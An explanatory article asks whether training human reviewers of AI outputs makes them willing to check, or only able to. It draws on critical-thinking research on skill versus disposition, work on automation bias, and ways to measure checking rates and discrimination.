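# Does training human reviewers make them willing to scrutinize AI outputs, or only able to?

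## What is the difference between being able to check and being willing to?

People often grade, approve or override what AI systems produce, to catch mistakes before they do harm. Technology companies pay people to grade chatbot answers, hospitals ask doctors to judge the suggestions of diagnostic software, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Employers often train these reviewers to spot errors. But educational psychologists have long distinguished the skill of critical thinking from the disposition to use it, and a reviewer could finish training with only the skill.

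Suppose a woman reviews AI-written summaries of medical research for a publisher. In training, she gets twenty summaries, some of which cite papers that do not exist. These are planted errors, put there to test whether a reviewer catches them. She looks up every reference, finds every fake and passes. In her first week of work, she approves two hundred summaries without opening a single source.

Something similar happens in real offices, even when checking takes only a basic legal skill such as looking up a case. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken rules of professional conduct after the court discovered AI-invented legal authorities in a brief. The judge sanctioned two of them. The local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute, took responsibility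 for its errors and was not fined.

### Skill, disposition and habit

The publisher's test measured skill, which is what a person can do when asked and trying. The week at work depended on disposition, which is a person's tendency to use a skill unprompted when it is needed. Time's *7 Ways to Think More Strategically* quotes the education researcher Shari Tishman, who illustrated the difference by asking whether you could play a tune on a piano and whether you play regularly. Many people would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Facione, in *The Disposition Toward Critical Thinking* (2000), gives the examples of weeding the garden and filing tax returns, which many people know how to do but don't get round to.

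A reviewer checks an output only when both able and willing to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* entry illustrates the difference with two people standing with lowered arms. A stroke victim cannot raise a paralysed arm, while a bystander at a rally where a speaker is calling for Nazi salutes can raise an arm but will not. An onlooker sees the same lowered arm in each case. Similarly, an employer who sees only that a reviewer approved the week's outputs without opening the sources cannot tell whether the reviewer lacked skill or willingness.

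Dispositions are also hard to see during a test. Ennis, in *Critical Thinking Dispositions* (1996), defines a disposition roughly as "a tendency to do something, given certain conditions", and compares it to the brittleness of glass, which shows only when the glass is struck. He adds that people can often feign a disposition when they know what the assessment is for. The imaginary reviewer had no need to feign anything, because her employer had told her that there were fakes and that her task was to find them. *Intelligence in the Wild*, a paper in the library of Harvard's Project Zero, observes that people are told exactly which intellectual task to attempt in carefully framed tests, but not in everyday circumstances.

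Two rather different things can be missing from a disposition. Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993), in *Beyond Abilities*, distinguish inclination from sensitivity to occasion. Inclination, in the sense that matters most here, is motivation: wanting to make the effort. Sensitivity to occasion is noticing that this is a moment to think critically. The reviewer may find looking up references tedious and decide against it, or it may never strike her that a fluent, well-formatted summary is something to doubt. (Perkins and his co-authors count ability as a third part of a disposition. Ennis objects, and for the present question it is clearer to keep ability separate, since the whole issue is whether people can have it without the rest.)

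Habit is a different matter, although psychologists' terms don't always make the distinction clear. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, call habits "learned dispositions to repeat past responses". Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, concede that no single definition is correct and prefer to describe habit as a process in which a cue in the surroundings automatically triggers an impulse to act, because the person has repeatedly acted that way in the presence of the cue. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell the story of a professor who heads for his usual door although he knows that builders have closed it. The familiar path triggers his usual response, and he stops to think only when he reaches the barrier.

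A disposition to check has to move the reviewer even when no familiar cue does, and keep her going through work that is slow and mostly turns up nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes inquiry as effortful and in need of an internal push, and suggests that habit alone is unlikely to sustain a critical thinker. Habit can still help. Gardner and colleagues point out that a cue can start a complicated activity that the person then carries out deliberately. For example, a reviewer may habitually click the first reference whenever a new summary appears on her screen, but she still has to compare the source with the summary consciously.

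Habit can also work against the reviewer. Habits form through repetition in a stable setting, such as giving two hundred approvals on the same screen with the same button. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* holds that changing people's intentions has limited impact on an established habit. If so, a lecture on the dangers of invented citations might change what the reviewer intends to do, yet leave her pressing "approve" as before. Gardner and colleagues are less pessimistic, and think that a strong and stable intention may override the habit in the long run.

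### What counts as checking

For a reviewer, checking an AI output means consulting evidence independent of that output before accepting or rejecting it. The checking rate is the share of outputs a reviewer checks when checking is optional. The reviewer had to consult the references in the training test, so the test could not measure her checking rate, which was zero in her first week.

Reading a summary closely and finding it plausible is not checking, and neither is asking the same chatbot whether it is sure. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists opening source links, searching online and consulting other AI tools among the ways people verify AI outputs. Another AI tool is a doubtful source of independent evidence, because two models can make the same mistake. One student interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic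 adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) nonetheless treated agreement between AI answers as checking. Another, after finding fabricated references, began asking for a link to each paper and checking whether the paper existed.

A third student in those interviews had accepted a wrong answer about tax law, and concluded that judging such answers depends on knowing the field. Someone who is willing to check may open the source and still be unable to tell whether it supports the claim. Ennis similarly describes students who can see that a passage is confusing but do not know what to ask about it.

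### Who the reviewers are

"Reviewer" covers anyone whose job includes judging AI outputs, and the jobs differ a good deal.

Companies pay raters to grade or compare a model's outputs, often to produce data for training or testing the model. In a typical task, a rater sees two chatbot answers side by side and picks the better one. Raters check answers against the client's written guidelines and check any factual claims against outside sources.

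An operator supervises an automated or AI system in use and can override it. Examples include pilots flying on autopilot, control-room staff and drivers of cars that steer themselves. They check the system against other instruments, raw readings or the view through the windscreen. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same role, defining human oversight as a person's supervision of a system, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects.

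Doctors, lawyers and recruiters who take AI advice in their own work are reviewers too. They can check the advice against independent evidence such as the patient's scan, the law report or the applicant's file. They also have to make the decision, and Sterz and colleagues warn that this can conflict with judging the advice. For example, a personnel manager who is supposed to watch a hiring system for unfairness also has to pick the strongest candidates, and so may be reluctant to invite people the system ranks lower.

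Much of the older research on automation is about operators, whose work differs from raters' in ways that affect how far the findings apply to raters. An operator's mistake takes effect at once, usually in one place, and the operator may have only seconds to check other information. A rater's mistake harms nobody immediately, but it goes into a dataset and may influence how a later model answers many people. A rater also always has an output to judge, whereas an operator may have to notice that a warning has failed to appear.

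### The ways review goes wrong

Researchers use several overlapping terms for bad reliance on machines.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Using an automated aid's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing evidence | A writer runs the spellchecker and skips the proofreading |
| Complacency | Monitoring or checking a system less than its reliability warrants | A driver answers emails while the car steers itself |
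| Commission error | Following a wrong recommendation from an automated aid | A driver follows the satnav into a one-way street, past the sign |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not report it | A writer misses "form" for "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it |
| Overreliance | Accepting wrong AI advice | A traveller misses a train after believing a chatbot's outdated timetable |
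| Underreliance | Rejecting right AI advice | A driver ignores a correct warning about a closed road and has to turn back |

Automation bias is a way of reaching judgements that can lead to omission and commission errors. People can make commission errors even when they check. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka uses the term both for cases where people follow an aid without verifying it against other available information and for cases where they follow it even though other information contradicts it. A greater willingness to check would help people who don't look, but it would do little for those who look and then follow the aid anyway.

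People can be complacent long before anything goes wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount how Tesla's then president wrote that, while trying the company's Autopilot, he had driven past exits because he was immersed in emails and calls. When the autothrottle of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 malfunctioned in 2021, the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest, although airline pilots know how to read them. The aircraft crashed. Whether a failure to check counts as complacency depends on how reliable the system is. Somebody who never rechecks a pocket calculator's sums is not complacent, because the calculator's record justifies not checking.

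*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier research in treating overreliance as an action, distinct from the feeling of trust. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole, even though the programmer may have the expertise to do otherwise. A reviewer can thus be suspicious of a system, say so on a questionnaire, and still overrely on it because she is short of time.

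### What training could change

AI-literacy training teaches how AI systems work, where they fail and how to evaluate their outputs. Oversight training prepares people for a specific job of monitoring, approving or overriding a system. Either could make reviewers better at finding errors without making them check more often. It could also make them check more often, or leave them more distrustful of all outputs with no better idea of which are wrong.

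Some invented numbers make the differences plain. Suppose that 10 of every 100 summaries contain a fake citation, that the reviewer opens the sources of 20 summaries chosen at random, and that she recognises half of the fakes she looks into. If she catches fakes only by checking, then on average

fakes caught = fakes present × checking rate × share recognised on checking = 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.

If training perfects her skill and changes nothing else, the last factor rises to 1 and she catches 2 fakes, while 8 still get through. As long as she picks summaries at random, the share of fakes she catches cannot exceed her checking rate. If training instead got her to check 80 summaries without improving her skill, she would catch 4, and if it did both, she would catch 8. Sensitivity to occasion could loosen the limit, since a reviewer with a good sense of which summaries look wrong might find most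 of the fakes in 20 well-chosen checks. The highest checking rate is therefore not always the best result, and a publisher that needed to re-research every summary from scratch would have little use for the AI.

Now suppose the course only frightens her. She opens nothing and rejects 40 of the 100 summaries on a general bad feeling. On average she rejects 4 fakes, as many as the reviewer who checked 80 summaries with unimproved skill, but also 36 summaries that were fine. The training has not improved her discrimination, which psychologists write as d′. Discrimination is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, apart from any general tendency to accept or reject. Counting only the fakes she rejected would make the training look like a success.

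Ennis would not call a reviewer a better critical thinker just for distrusting AI outputs. His list of dispositions includes taking a position when the evidence and reasons are sufficient, which he describes as a disposition not to be a sceptic. Distrust can be dangerous as well as wasteful. In a case study by Kahn and colleagues on the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system, a bias against the automation caused harm.

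### Why the difference matters for a safeguard

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if four conditions hold. The person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, have enough self-control to choose an action and carry it through, and have "fitting intentions", meaning they want to reduce the risks the job exists to reduce. On this account, someone unwilling to make the effort is ineffective even if they have the power and knowledge to intervene. The argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often capable overseers are unwilling.

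Having "fitting intentions" is also not quite the same as being disposed to check. The publisher's reviewer may sincerely intend to keep fakes out of print and still fail to notice when she should check. Her attention may also drift, which Sterz and colleagues treat as a loss of self-control. Their example is someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Each of these faults probably needs its own remedy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely, which depends on how the job is designed rather than on teaching the person to recognise errors.

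An organisation that mistakes skill for willingness will overestimate its protection. Kahn and colleagues warn that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" into crucial and even obvious errors, so a certificate of knowledge is weak evidence that someone will avoid them. With raters, the damage would be harder to see. If raters give high grades to fluent summaries without opening the sources, and the company trains its next model on those grades, invented citations earn the same reward as real ones.

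In the analysis by Sterz and colleagues, power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible, even without fitting intentions. A trained reviewer who could check but doesn't bother is therefore fully responsible for the fakes she approves. Her employer can blame her, but that doesn't prevent the fakes from being published.

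## Do critical-thinking skill and disposition go together, and can the disposition be taught?

Researchers who measured both critical-thinking skill and the disposition to use it mostly found a weak relationship between them, though many early writers on the subject expected the two to go together. Teaching a publisher's reviewers to recognise fake citations therefore may not make them start opening the sources. Teaching seems to raise scores on tests of both skill and disposition, but most of the evidence about dispositions comes from people's descriptions of themselves, which are a poor guide to what they would do with two hundred summaries to approve.

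### How the distinction developed

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists explained intelligent behaviour in terms of abilities. Perkins and Tishman (2001) note that even theories that challenged IQ, such as Howard Gardner's multiple intelligences, described what people can do when asked. They credit Ennis with starting the modern interest in dispositions in 1986, when he argued that abilities alone could not account for good thinking and included dispositions alongside them in a taxonomy.

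Other theorists soon made their own lists. Nieto and Saiz (2011), in *Skills and dispositions of critical thinking*, note that most lists of skills include spotting assumptions and judging whether a source is credible. The lists of dispositions vary more, but they often include delaying judgement and questioning oneself.

In 1990, a panel of 46 experts led by Facione finished a two-year attempt to agree on a definition of critical thinking. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions and revise their views after seeing one another's answers. The panel defined it as purposeful, self-regulatory judgement and named its core skills, including analysis, evaluation and inference. It also described the ideal critical thinker as, among many other things, "diligent in seeking relevant information".

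The panel disagreed about whether those traits belonged in the definition. According to Facione, most members thought they did not. Many worried that a person could be skilled at critical thinking and still use that skill unfairly, and they did not want to confuse thinking well with being good. The experts still guessed that skill and disposition would be strongly correlated.

### What people miss when nobody prompts them

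Perkins and Tishman asked whether people who fail to use their abilities lack inclination or sensitivity to occasion. Their group's earliest experiment showed that something was missing, but not which of the two. The researchers asked 320 people, from high-school freshmen to adults long out of education, to think about a current controversy and explain their reasoning. On average, people gave about a third as many considerations for the other side as for their own, even counting objections they dismissed at once. In follow-up studies with secondary-school pupils, the experimenter then pressed for more arguments. The pupils produced them easily, which showed that they had been able to think of them all along. The number of arguments for the other side rose by an average of 700 per cent, though from a low base.

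To find out why people don't use such abilities, the group wrote short stories with flaws in the characters' thinking. In one, a Mrs Perez learns that her employer is relocating. She decides to move too, although neither she nor her daughter much wants to, because she can think of no other choice. Each pupil worked through three tasks:

1. Read the story, underline any poor thinking and explain in the margin what is wrong with it.
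2. Consider that some of Mrs Perez's friends think she should have looked for more options and others think she tried hard enough, and say what your own thinking would be in her place.
3. List several other options for Mrs Perez.

A pupil who saw the problem only at the second task was inclined to think it through but had not noticed it at first. If a pupil came up with options only at the third task, they were able to do so but had not, even after a strong hint.

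The researchers gave four such stories, each with two flaws, to 64 eighth graders, who are usually 13 or 14. The pupils' scores rose considerably with each later task. The gains would have been small if ability had been the obstacle, so the main difficulty was noticing the flaws. A second experiment, with 105 participants, left out the middle task and compared noticing with ability over 18 pairs of tasks. The average score was 31.8 when participants had to find the flaw themselves and 44.7 when the researchers asked directly for the missing thinking, a gap of almost one and a half standard deviations.

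The pupils may not have been on the alert for flaws. To test this, the researchers had another 105 eighth graders read eight one-page stories containing 30 flaws. Some pupils were told to adopt a critical frame of mind and given a sheet of five prompts, such as one suggesting that a given point in a story might be a place to look for an alternative explanation. For some pupils, the researchers also underlined the flaws.

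| Result | Without prompt sheet | With prompt sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws noticed, when not underlined | 40% | 37% |
| Flaws noticed and adequately explained, when not underlined | 35% | 31% |
| Flaws adequately explained, when underlined | 67% | 85% |

The prompt sheet did not help pupils notice flaws, but it did help them explain a flaw once somebody had pointed it out. Perkins and Tishman compare this with an experiment by Stephen Norris, in which people given guidelines on the kinds of thinking a critical-thinking test called for did no better than people without them. A publisher that gives its reviewers a checklist and tells them to be sceptical is doing something similar, and on this evidence might not get the scrutiny it wants.

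These results may not apply to paid reviewers, though. The pupils knew they were looking for poor thinking, and underlining a sentence took almost no effort. Opening a source and reading it takes time that a reviewer could use to finish the day's quota. The experiments may therefore make inclination look like a smaller problem than it is at work.

It is also unclear how separate noticing is from ability. In the experiment with 18 pairs of tasks, scores on the two correlated at .72, so people who were better at supplying the missing thinking also tended to be better at noticing that it was missing. But noticing correlated less with school grades (.36) than ability did (.61). Perkins and Tishman call the pattern ambiguous, which seems right. If noticing is partly a matter of ability, teaching people more about errors could help them notice more occasions to check, even if it did not increase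 their motivation.

### What the tests ask

Most research on the question has used questionnaires and exams, which are much quicker to mark than stories. Facione and his colleagues developed the two tests most relevant here.

The California Critical Thinking Skills Test is a multiple-choice exam about more or less everyday problems. It requires no specialist knowledge, and a fifteen-year-old should be able to read it. People receive scores for analysis, inference, evaluation, and deductive and inductive reasoning. Among 143 graduate nursing students, total scores correlated at .72 with scores on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. Both exams evidently measure much the same thing, which is how well people reason when they know they are being graded.

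The California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory is a questionnaire. The team wrote 225 statements based on the Delphi panel's ideal thinker, tried out 150 of them and kept 75. People mark how far they agree with each statement on a six-point scale. EdInstruments' *California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory (CCTDI)* gives the range of total scores as 70 to 420, with anything above 280 counting as a positive disposition. The total is the sum of seven scales:

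- truth-seeking, or wanting the best available knowledge even when it goes against one's own views
- open-mindedness towards differing opinions
- analyticity, which includes attending to what a proposal implies
- systematicity, or tackling problems in an orderly and focused way
- confidence in one's own reasoning
- inquisitiveness
- maturity of judgement, which includes seeing that a problem may have more than one solution

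One of the statements used to measure truth-seeking is "To get people to agree with me I would give any reason that worked." Agreeing with it lowers the score. So does agreeing that, given four reasons for something and one against, you would go with the four. A truth-seeker is meant to ask how good the reasons are.

Need for cognition, a narrower trait that the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced in 1982, is the readiness to take on mentally demanding activities and to enjoy them. People rate how well certain statements describe them, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" or one about feeling relief rather than satisfaction after a lot of mental effort. Perkins and Tishman cite a review in which the trait's correlations with intelligence ranged from −.03 to .32, so people who most enjoy thinking are not much more intelligent than others. But enjoying hard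 problems is different from being willing to check, because checking can involve dull work such as looking up thirty references, which someone who loves puzzles may find duller than most people do.

Actively open-minded thinking is closer to what a reviewer needs. The idea comes from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who described good thinking as a search for possibilities and evidence, and distinguished the capacity to search from the disposition to do it. An actively open-minded thinker looks for evidence against a favoured conclusion and weighs it fairly. Questionnaires typically measure the trait by how strongly respondents agree that people should consider evidence against their beliefs.

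Self-ratings of this kind help predict how well people judge arguments. Keith Stanovich and Richard West recorded people's opinions on controversial topics and later had them judge the quality of arguments about those topics. Perkins and Tishman report that measures of open-mindedness and dogmatism helped predict how well people did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in cognitive ability. *Intelligence in the Wild* draws a similar conclusion from its review of several such traits. But Stanovich and West asked their participants to evaluate the arguments, so the result doesn't show who would have done so unasked.

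People may answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, but Facione has some evidence that this matters less than one might expect. When 902 women answered ten of the inventory's items as part of a health survey, their answers were unrelated to a standard measure of the wish to make a good impression. The national average for American college students on truth-seeking is also only in the ambivalent range, even though the approved answers are so obvious that teachers find the items amusing.

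However, a reviewer whose manager will read her answers has more reason to pretend than a student filling in a research questionnaire. Facione himself suspects that a Japanese translation of the inventory led engineering and nursing students to describe how a person ought to be rather than how they were.

Faking may distort questionnaires less than people's honest ignorance of their own lapses. A reviewer who never notices when she should check won't remember failing to, so she can sincerely call herself careful. Perkins and Tishman suspect that need for cognition, because it is self-assessed, reflects people's inclination to think more than their sensitivity to occasions that call for it. If so, questionnaires are weakest at measuring sensitivity, the part of the disposition that Perkins and Tishman's pupils had the most trouble with. The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, a newer questionnaire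 about how people treat AI outputs, has the same weakness.

### How closely skill and disposition are related

The published correlations between the two California tests conflict. Two pilot samples gave .66 and .67, which would mean that skilled thinkers are usually also disposed to think critically. Yet Facione, who helped create both tests and had no obvious reason to play down a link, concluded in 2000 that "for all practical purposes the hypothesized correlations are not evident".

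The table gives the correlations in Facione's review. The last column expresses each correlation in a form that is easier to picture, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Its value would be 50 if skill and disposition were unrelated.

| Group | People | Correlation | Of 100 people in the top half for skill, how many are in the top half for disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth graders | 193 | .41 | 63 |
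| Nursing undergraduates | 328 | .32 | 60 |
| Nursing students starting their programmes | 1,557 | .20 | 56 |
| Nursing students finishing their programmes | 793 | .17 | 55 |
| Accounting professionals | 133 | .09 | 53 |

Some of the conflict is about wording. Facione means that the correlation is too small to be of much use, not that it is zero. In a group of 1,557 people, a correlation of .20 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but differences in disposition would account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in skill.

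Correlations of .66 and .20 are far apart. At .66, the figure in the pilot samples, about 73 of every 100 people in the top half for skill would also be in the top half for disposition. Chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the gap unless the samples were very small. Even with only 20 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of .66 would run from about .31 to .85, which excludes .20.

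The later correlations may also be weaker because people within each group had similar scores, which shrinks correlations. Nursing students have all passed through similar selection, which could plausibly explain why they show a weaker correlation than the tenth graders. If skill scores were half as spread out as in the school sample, a correlation of .41 would fall to about .22. For .66 to fall to .20, though, the spread would have to shrink to less than a quarter of its original size, which is hard to believe.

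Building the inventory may also have inflated the pilot figures, because a questionnaire tuned on one group often performs less well on the next. But the developers chose items that fitted the rest of the questionnaire, not items that matched the skills test, so tuning is at best a partial explanation. None of these suggestions fully accounts for the pilot results. The lower figures deserve more weight because the nursing data cover thousands of students at 50 programmes.

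Measurement error lowers the observed correlation between skill and disposition, but probably not by much. Suppose the skills test had a reliability of .67, a figure Ennis and Norris once suggested for such tests, and the disposition inventory had one of .80. Correcting for both would raise the correlation among new nursing students from .20 to about .27.

Later studies mostly support the same conclusion. Suda, Oka and colleagues gave 70 Japanese university students a critical-thinking test in English and a disposition questionnaire in Japanese, and found a correlation of −.07 between the scores (*The Relationship Between Critical Thinking Dispositions and Skills of Japanese EFL Learners*). With so few students, the true correlation could still be weakly positive, but it is unlikely to be as strong as the tenth graders'. Suda and colleagues also describe an American study with correlations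 between .05 and .20, and an earlier Japanese study that found no significant overall relationship.

They mention one partial exception, a study of 228 Canadian students that found a significant relationship between skill and disposition. About 85 per cent of the students had an adequate disposition on the inventory, but only 38 per cent had adequate skills. The two cut-offs aren't directly comparable, but the students seem to have had the opposite problem from the publisher's reviewer, since many lacked the skills even though they reported being willing to use them.

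An employer who knows only that a reviewer passed a skills test therefore knows little about her disposition. Training her skill could still change her disposition, because these correlations compare different people and don't directly show how one person changes as she learns. Facione reports that nursing students with a stronger disposition at the start of their programmes had somewhat better skills at the end (a correlation of .23), and takes this to mean that the disposition helped them learn. That may be so, but disposition and skill already correlated at .20 on entry, so much of the later correlation could reflect the earlier one.

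### Whether teaching changes the disposition

Experiments on teaching are a better guide to whether the disposition can be taught. Across 341 comparisons from controlled studies that used standardised tests, teaching critical thinking raised general skill by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, which would put the average taught student at about the 62nd percentile of untaught students. The average gain in dispositions was 0.23 standard deviations, or roughly the 59th percentile, but that estimate rests on only 25 comparisons.

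The difference between 0.30 and 0.23 is too small, and the disposition studies are too few, to show that dispositions are harder to teach. The results behind these averages also varied a lot. In nearly a quarter of the skill comparisons, the taught group did worse than the control group.

Discussion and work on realistic problems were associated with larger gains in skill, and courses that combined both with individual mentoring had the largest gains. The 25 comparisons for dispositions were too few to explore in detail whether the same methods change them. Facione advises teachers to model the disposition by seeking the truth and keeping an open mind in front of their students.

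A gain on a disposition questionnaire is also harder to interpret than a gain on an exam. Students who have spent a term hearing that good thinkers look for evidence know which answers their teacher wants. Some may have only learned to give those answers, and others may sincerely value evidence more without looking for it more often. A reviewer could score higher after training by agreeing more strongly that sources matter, without opening any sources.

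*Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), by Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel, combined 71 research reports on how students change at college and found that critical-thinking skills and dispositions both improve substantially. A summary by the American Educational Research Association, *Study Snapshot* (2015), puts the gain in skill over four years at the equivalent of moving from the 50th to the 72nd percentile, but gives no figure for dispositions. Some of the improvement may come from students getting older rather than from college.

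Less encouragingly, adding lessons in general critical thinking did not produce larger gains in the long run. Nursing programmes emphasise critical thinking, yet nursing students improved no more than others. This need not contradict the experiments, which often tested people soon after a course. Students who take a special course may lose their early lead, or their classmates may catch up by writing essays and arguing in seminars. Either way, a good result at the end of a course is weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

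Newer research has not settled the matter. Across 45 studies of college teaching published between 2010 and 2023, the tests often did not match the researchers' own definitions of critical thinking. Many of the reports also left out details of the teaching that a reader would need to judge what caused any improvement.

Edward Glaser's 1941 experiment on teaching critical thinking gives one reason for optimism. He concluded that the attitude of wanting evidence for beliefs was the part of critical thinking most likely to carry over from one subject to another. Skill in reasoning seemed to depend much more on knowing the subject. If he was right, a reviewer who learned to want evidence for medical summaries might also want it for legal ones, but would need legal knowledge to judge it.

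### Whether skill and disposition are enough

Nieto and Saiz argue that someone with both the skills and the disposition may still not think critically. They draw on the philosopher Sharon Bailin, who holds that students can learn what evidence, reasons and conclusions are without understanding their purpose. On this view, people also need to understand why claims require justification.

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn describes how this understanding may develop. Small children treat statements as copies of reality. Later, they come to think that statements can be true or false and that the facts, or an expert, can settle which. Adolescents often decide that everyone is entitled to an opinion and that all opinions are equally right. Kuhn thinks only a minority reach the view that some opinions have better support than others and that argument can show which. Someone who believes that experts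 have the answers, or that no answer is better than another, will see little point in weighing reasons. Kuhn found that people with the more mature view also tend to argue better, although a correlation can't show that the view improves their arguing.

The belief that evidence matters may not be a third ingredient, separate from skill and disposition. Facione describes a person's dispositions as a combination of attitudes, intentions, values and beliefs, which could include this one. Nieto and Saiz could reply that even if the belief is part of disposition, it still needs to be taught in its own right, and that neither drills in spotting errors nor telling people to be careful will teach it.

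How much a reviewer's beliefs about knowledge matter probably depends on the task. She can see that a cited paper doesn't exist whatever those beliefs are. When the paper exists and she has to check whether it supports the summary, she must believe that a confident, well-written sentence can be better or worse supported, and that she can find out by reading the paper. If she regards the AI as an authority, or the summary as one acceptable interpretation among many, she may open the source only because the rules require it.

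## How can a reviewer's willingness to check be measured?

The best test of willingness is to compare how many errors a reviewer finds when her employer tells her to look for them with how many she finds in ordinary work, when she doesn't know which outputs are a test. If she finds most of the errors when told to look but few in ordinary work, she is able to check but usually doesn't. A questionnaire or an error count alone cannot show this.

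### What a count of caught errors leaves out

If unchecked errors get through, as in the earlier example of the fake citations, then

chance of catching an error = checking rate × chance of detecting the error when checking.

Suppose the publisher's reviewer opens the sources of 30 per cent of summaries and recognises 80 per cent of the fakes she looks into. She catches 0.30 × 0.80 = 24 per cent of the fakes. A course that taught her to recognise 95 per cent of the fakes she looks into would raise this only to 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5 per cent. A course that doubled her checking without changing her skill would raise it to 0.60 × 0.80 = 48 per cent.

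The publisher cannot tell from the catch rate alone how often a reviewer checks or how well she recognises fakes. A colleague who checks 80 per cent of summaries and recognises 30 per cent of the fakes among them also catches 24 per cent, but she needs training in recognising fakes rather than in checking more often. If both women's scores rise after a course, the publisher still can't tell from the scores whether they are checking more summaries or recognising more of the fakes they check.

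Gains in skill are also hard to detect in people who rarely check. The publisher would need about 1,500 planted errors before the course and another 1,500 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 24 to 28.5 per cent in the share caught, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need about 60 each time to detect a rise to 48 per cent.

Strictly, the checking rate in the formula is the rate for outputs that are wrong. A reviewer who is good at spotting suspicious summaries might check 30 per cent of all summaries but 60 per cent of the fakes. An employer who records both figures can use the gap between them to gauge her sensitivity to occasion, meaning how well she chooses what to check.

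### Better judgement or more rejection

A reviewer can also catch more errors by rejecting more outputs, both right and wrong, like the reviewer whose course only frightened her. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 outputs, 20 wrong and 80 right, and flags those she thinks are wrong. The table shows her results before training and after two different courses.

| | Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | Right outputs flagged (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ |
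|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 8 | 80 | 1.03 |
| After course A | 14 | 24 | 70 | 1.05 |
| After course B | 14 | 8 | 86 | 1.81 |

The last column gives her discrimination, which psychologists calculate as

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs flagged) − z(share of right outputs flagged).

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 40 per cent gives −0.25 and 10 per cent gives −1.28. Before training, the reviewer flags 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and 10 per cent of the right ones, so her d′ is −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03. A reviewer who flagged the same share of right and wrong outputs would have a d′ of 0, however large that share was.

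Both courses raise the number of errors the reviewer catches from 8 to 14. After course A, though, she also flags three times as many good outputs and her d′ barely changes, so she has only become more willing to reject outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the term "criterion" for the amount of evidence a person needs before deciding, and warns that scores for accuracy, or for agreement with the AI, can hide a change in it. Researchers usually calculate the criterion as minus the average of the two z values. Course A lowers it from 0.77 to 0, which means the reviewer now needs less evidence to flag an output.

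A leaning towards accepting or rejecting AI advice isn't always a fault. In a mathematical model of advice-taking, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that people do best with no leaning when they and the AI are about equally accurate, and do better by accepting more advice when the AI is more accurate. The best leaning also depends on which mistakes do more harm. A publisher that most wants to avoid printing a fake citation may reasonably want reviewers who flag too much.

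d′ has two practical problems. It becomes infinite if a reviewer flags no right outputs, so researchers often add a half to each count and one to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. In the example, the correction would lower the first d′ only from 1.03 to 1.01. Chance is a bigger problem. With just 20 wrong outputs in each test, one reviewer's d′ could rise from 1.03 to 1.81 by luck, so an employer needs more planted errors or pooled results from many reviewers.

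Even a reliable d′ doesn't separate skill from willingness. Suppose the reviewer who checks 30 per cent of summaries and recognises 80 per cent of the fakes she checks also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound summaries she checks. Her d′ is 1.46. If she checks twice as many summaries with the same skill, it rises to 1.83. The employer needs to know how often she checks to tell whether her skill or her willingness has changed.

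### Asking reviewers how often they check

The cheapest way to find out is to ask. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, by Gabriel Lau and colleagues, describes six studies with 1,341 participants that produced the 13-item Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The statements fall into three groups:

- verification (five statements), such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable"
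- motivation to understand AI (four statements), such as "I try to understand why AI gives different answers"
- reflection on responsible AI (four statements), including one about who gains or suffers from what AI says

The total score is the mean of the three group averages, so verification counts for only a third of it. A reviewer could raise her total by thinking more about AI's effect on the environment. An employer who cares about checking should look at the verification statements separately, though one of those is about whether checking is important rather than whether the person does it.

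The scores are fairly stable, as one would expect of a disposition. People's first and second scores correlated at .70 when they answered again after one week, and at .65 after two weeks. That is good enough for comparing groups but poor for judging one person. With a correlation of .65, a reviewer's score would have to change by about 1.6 standard deviations before chance became an unlikely explanation.

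Lau and colleagues also found that scores were unrelated to a measure of people's wish to look good (a correlation of .01 among 290 people), much as Facione had found for his inventory. But again, the managers of those 290 people would not read their answers.

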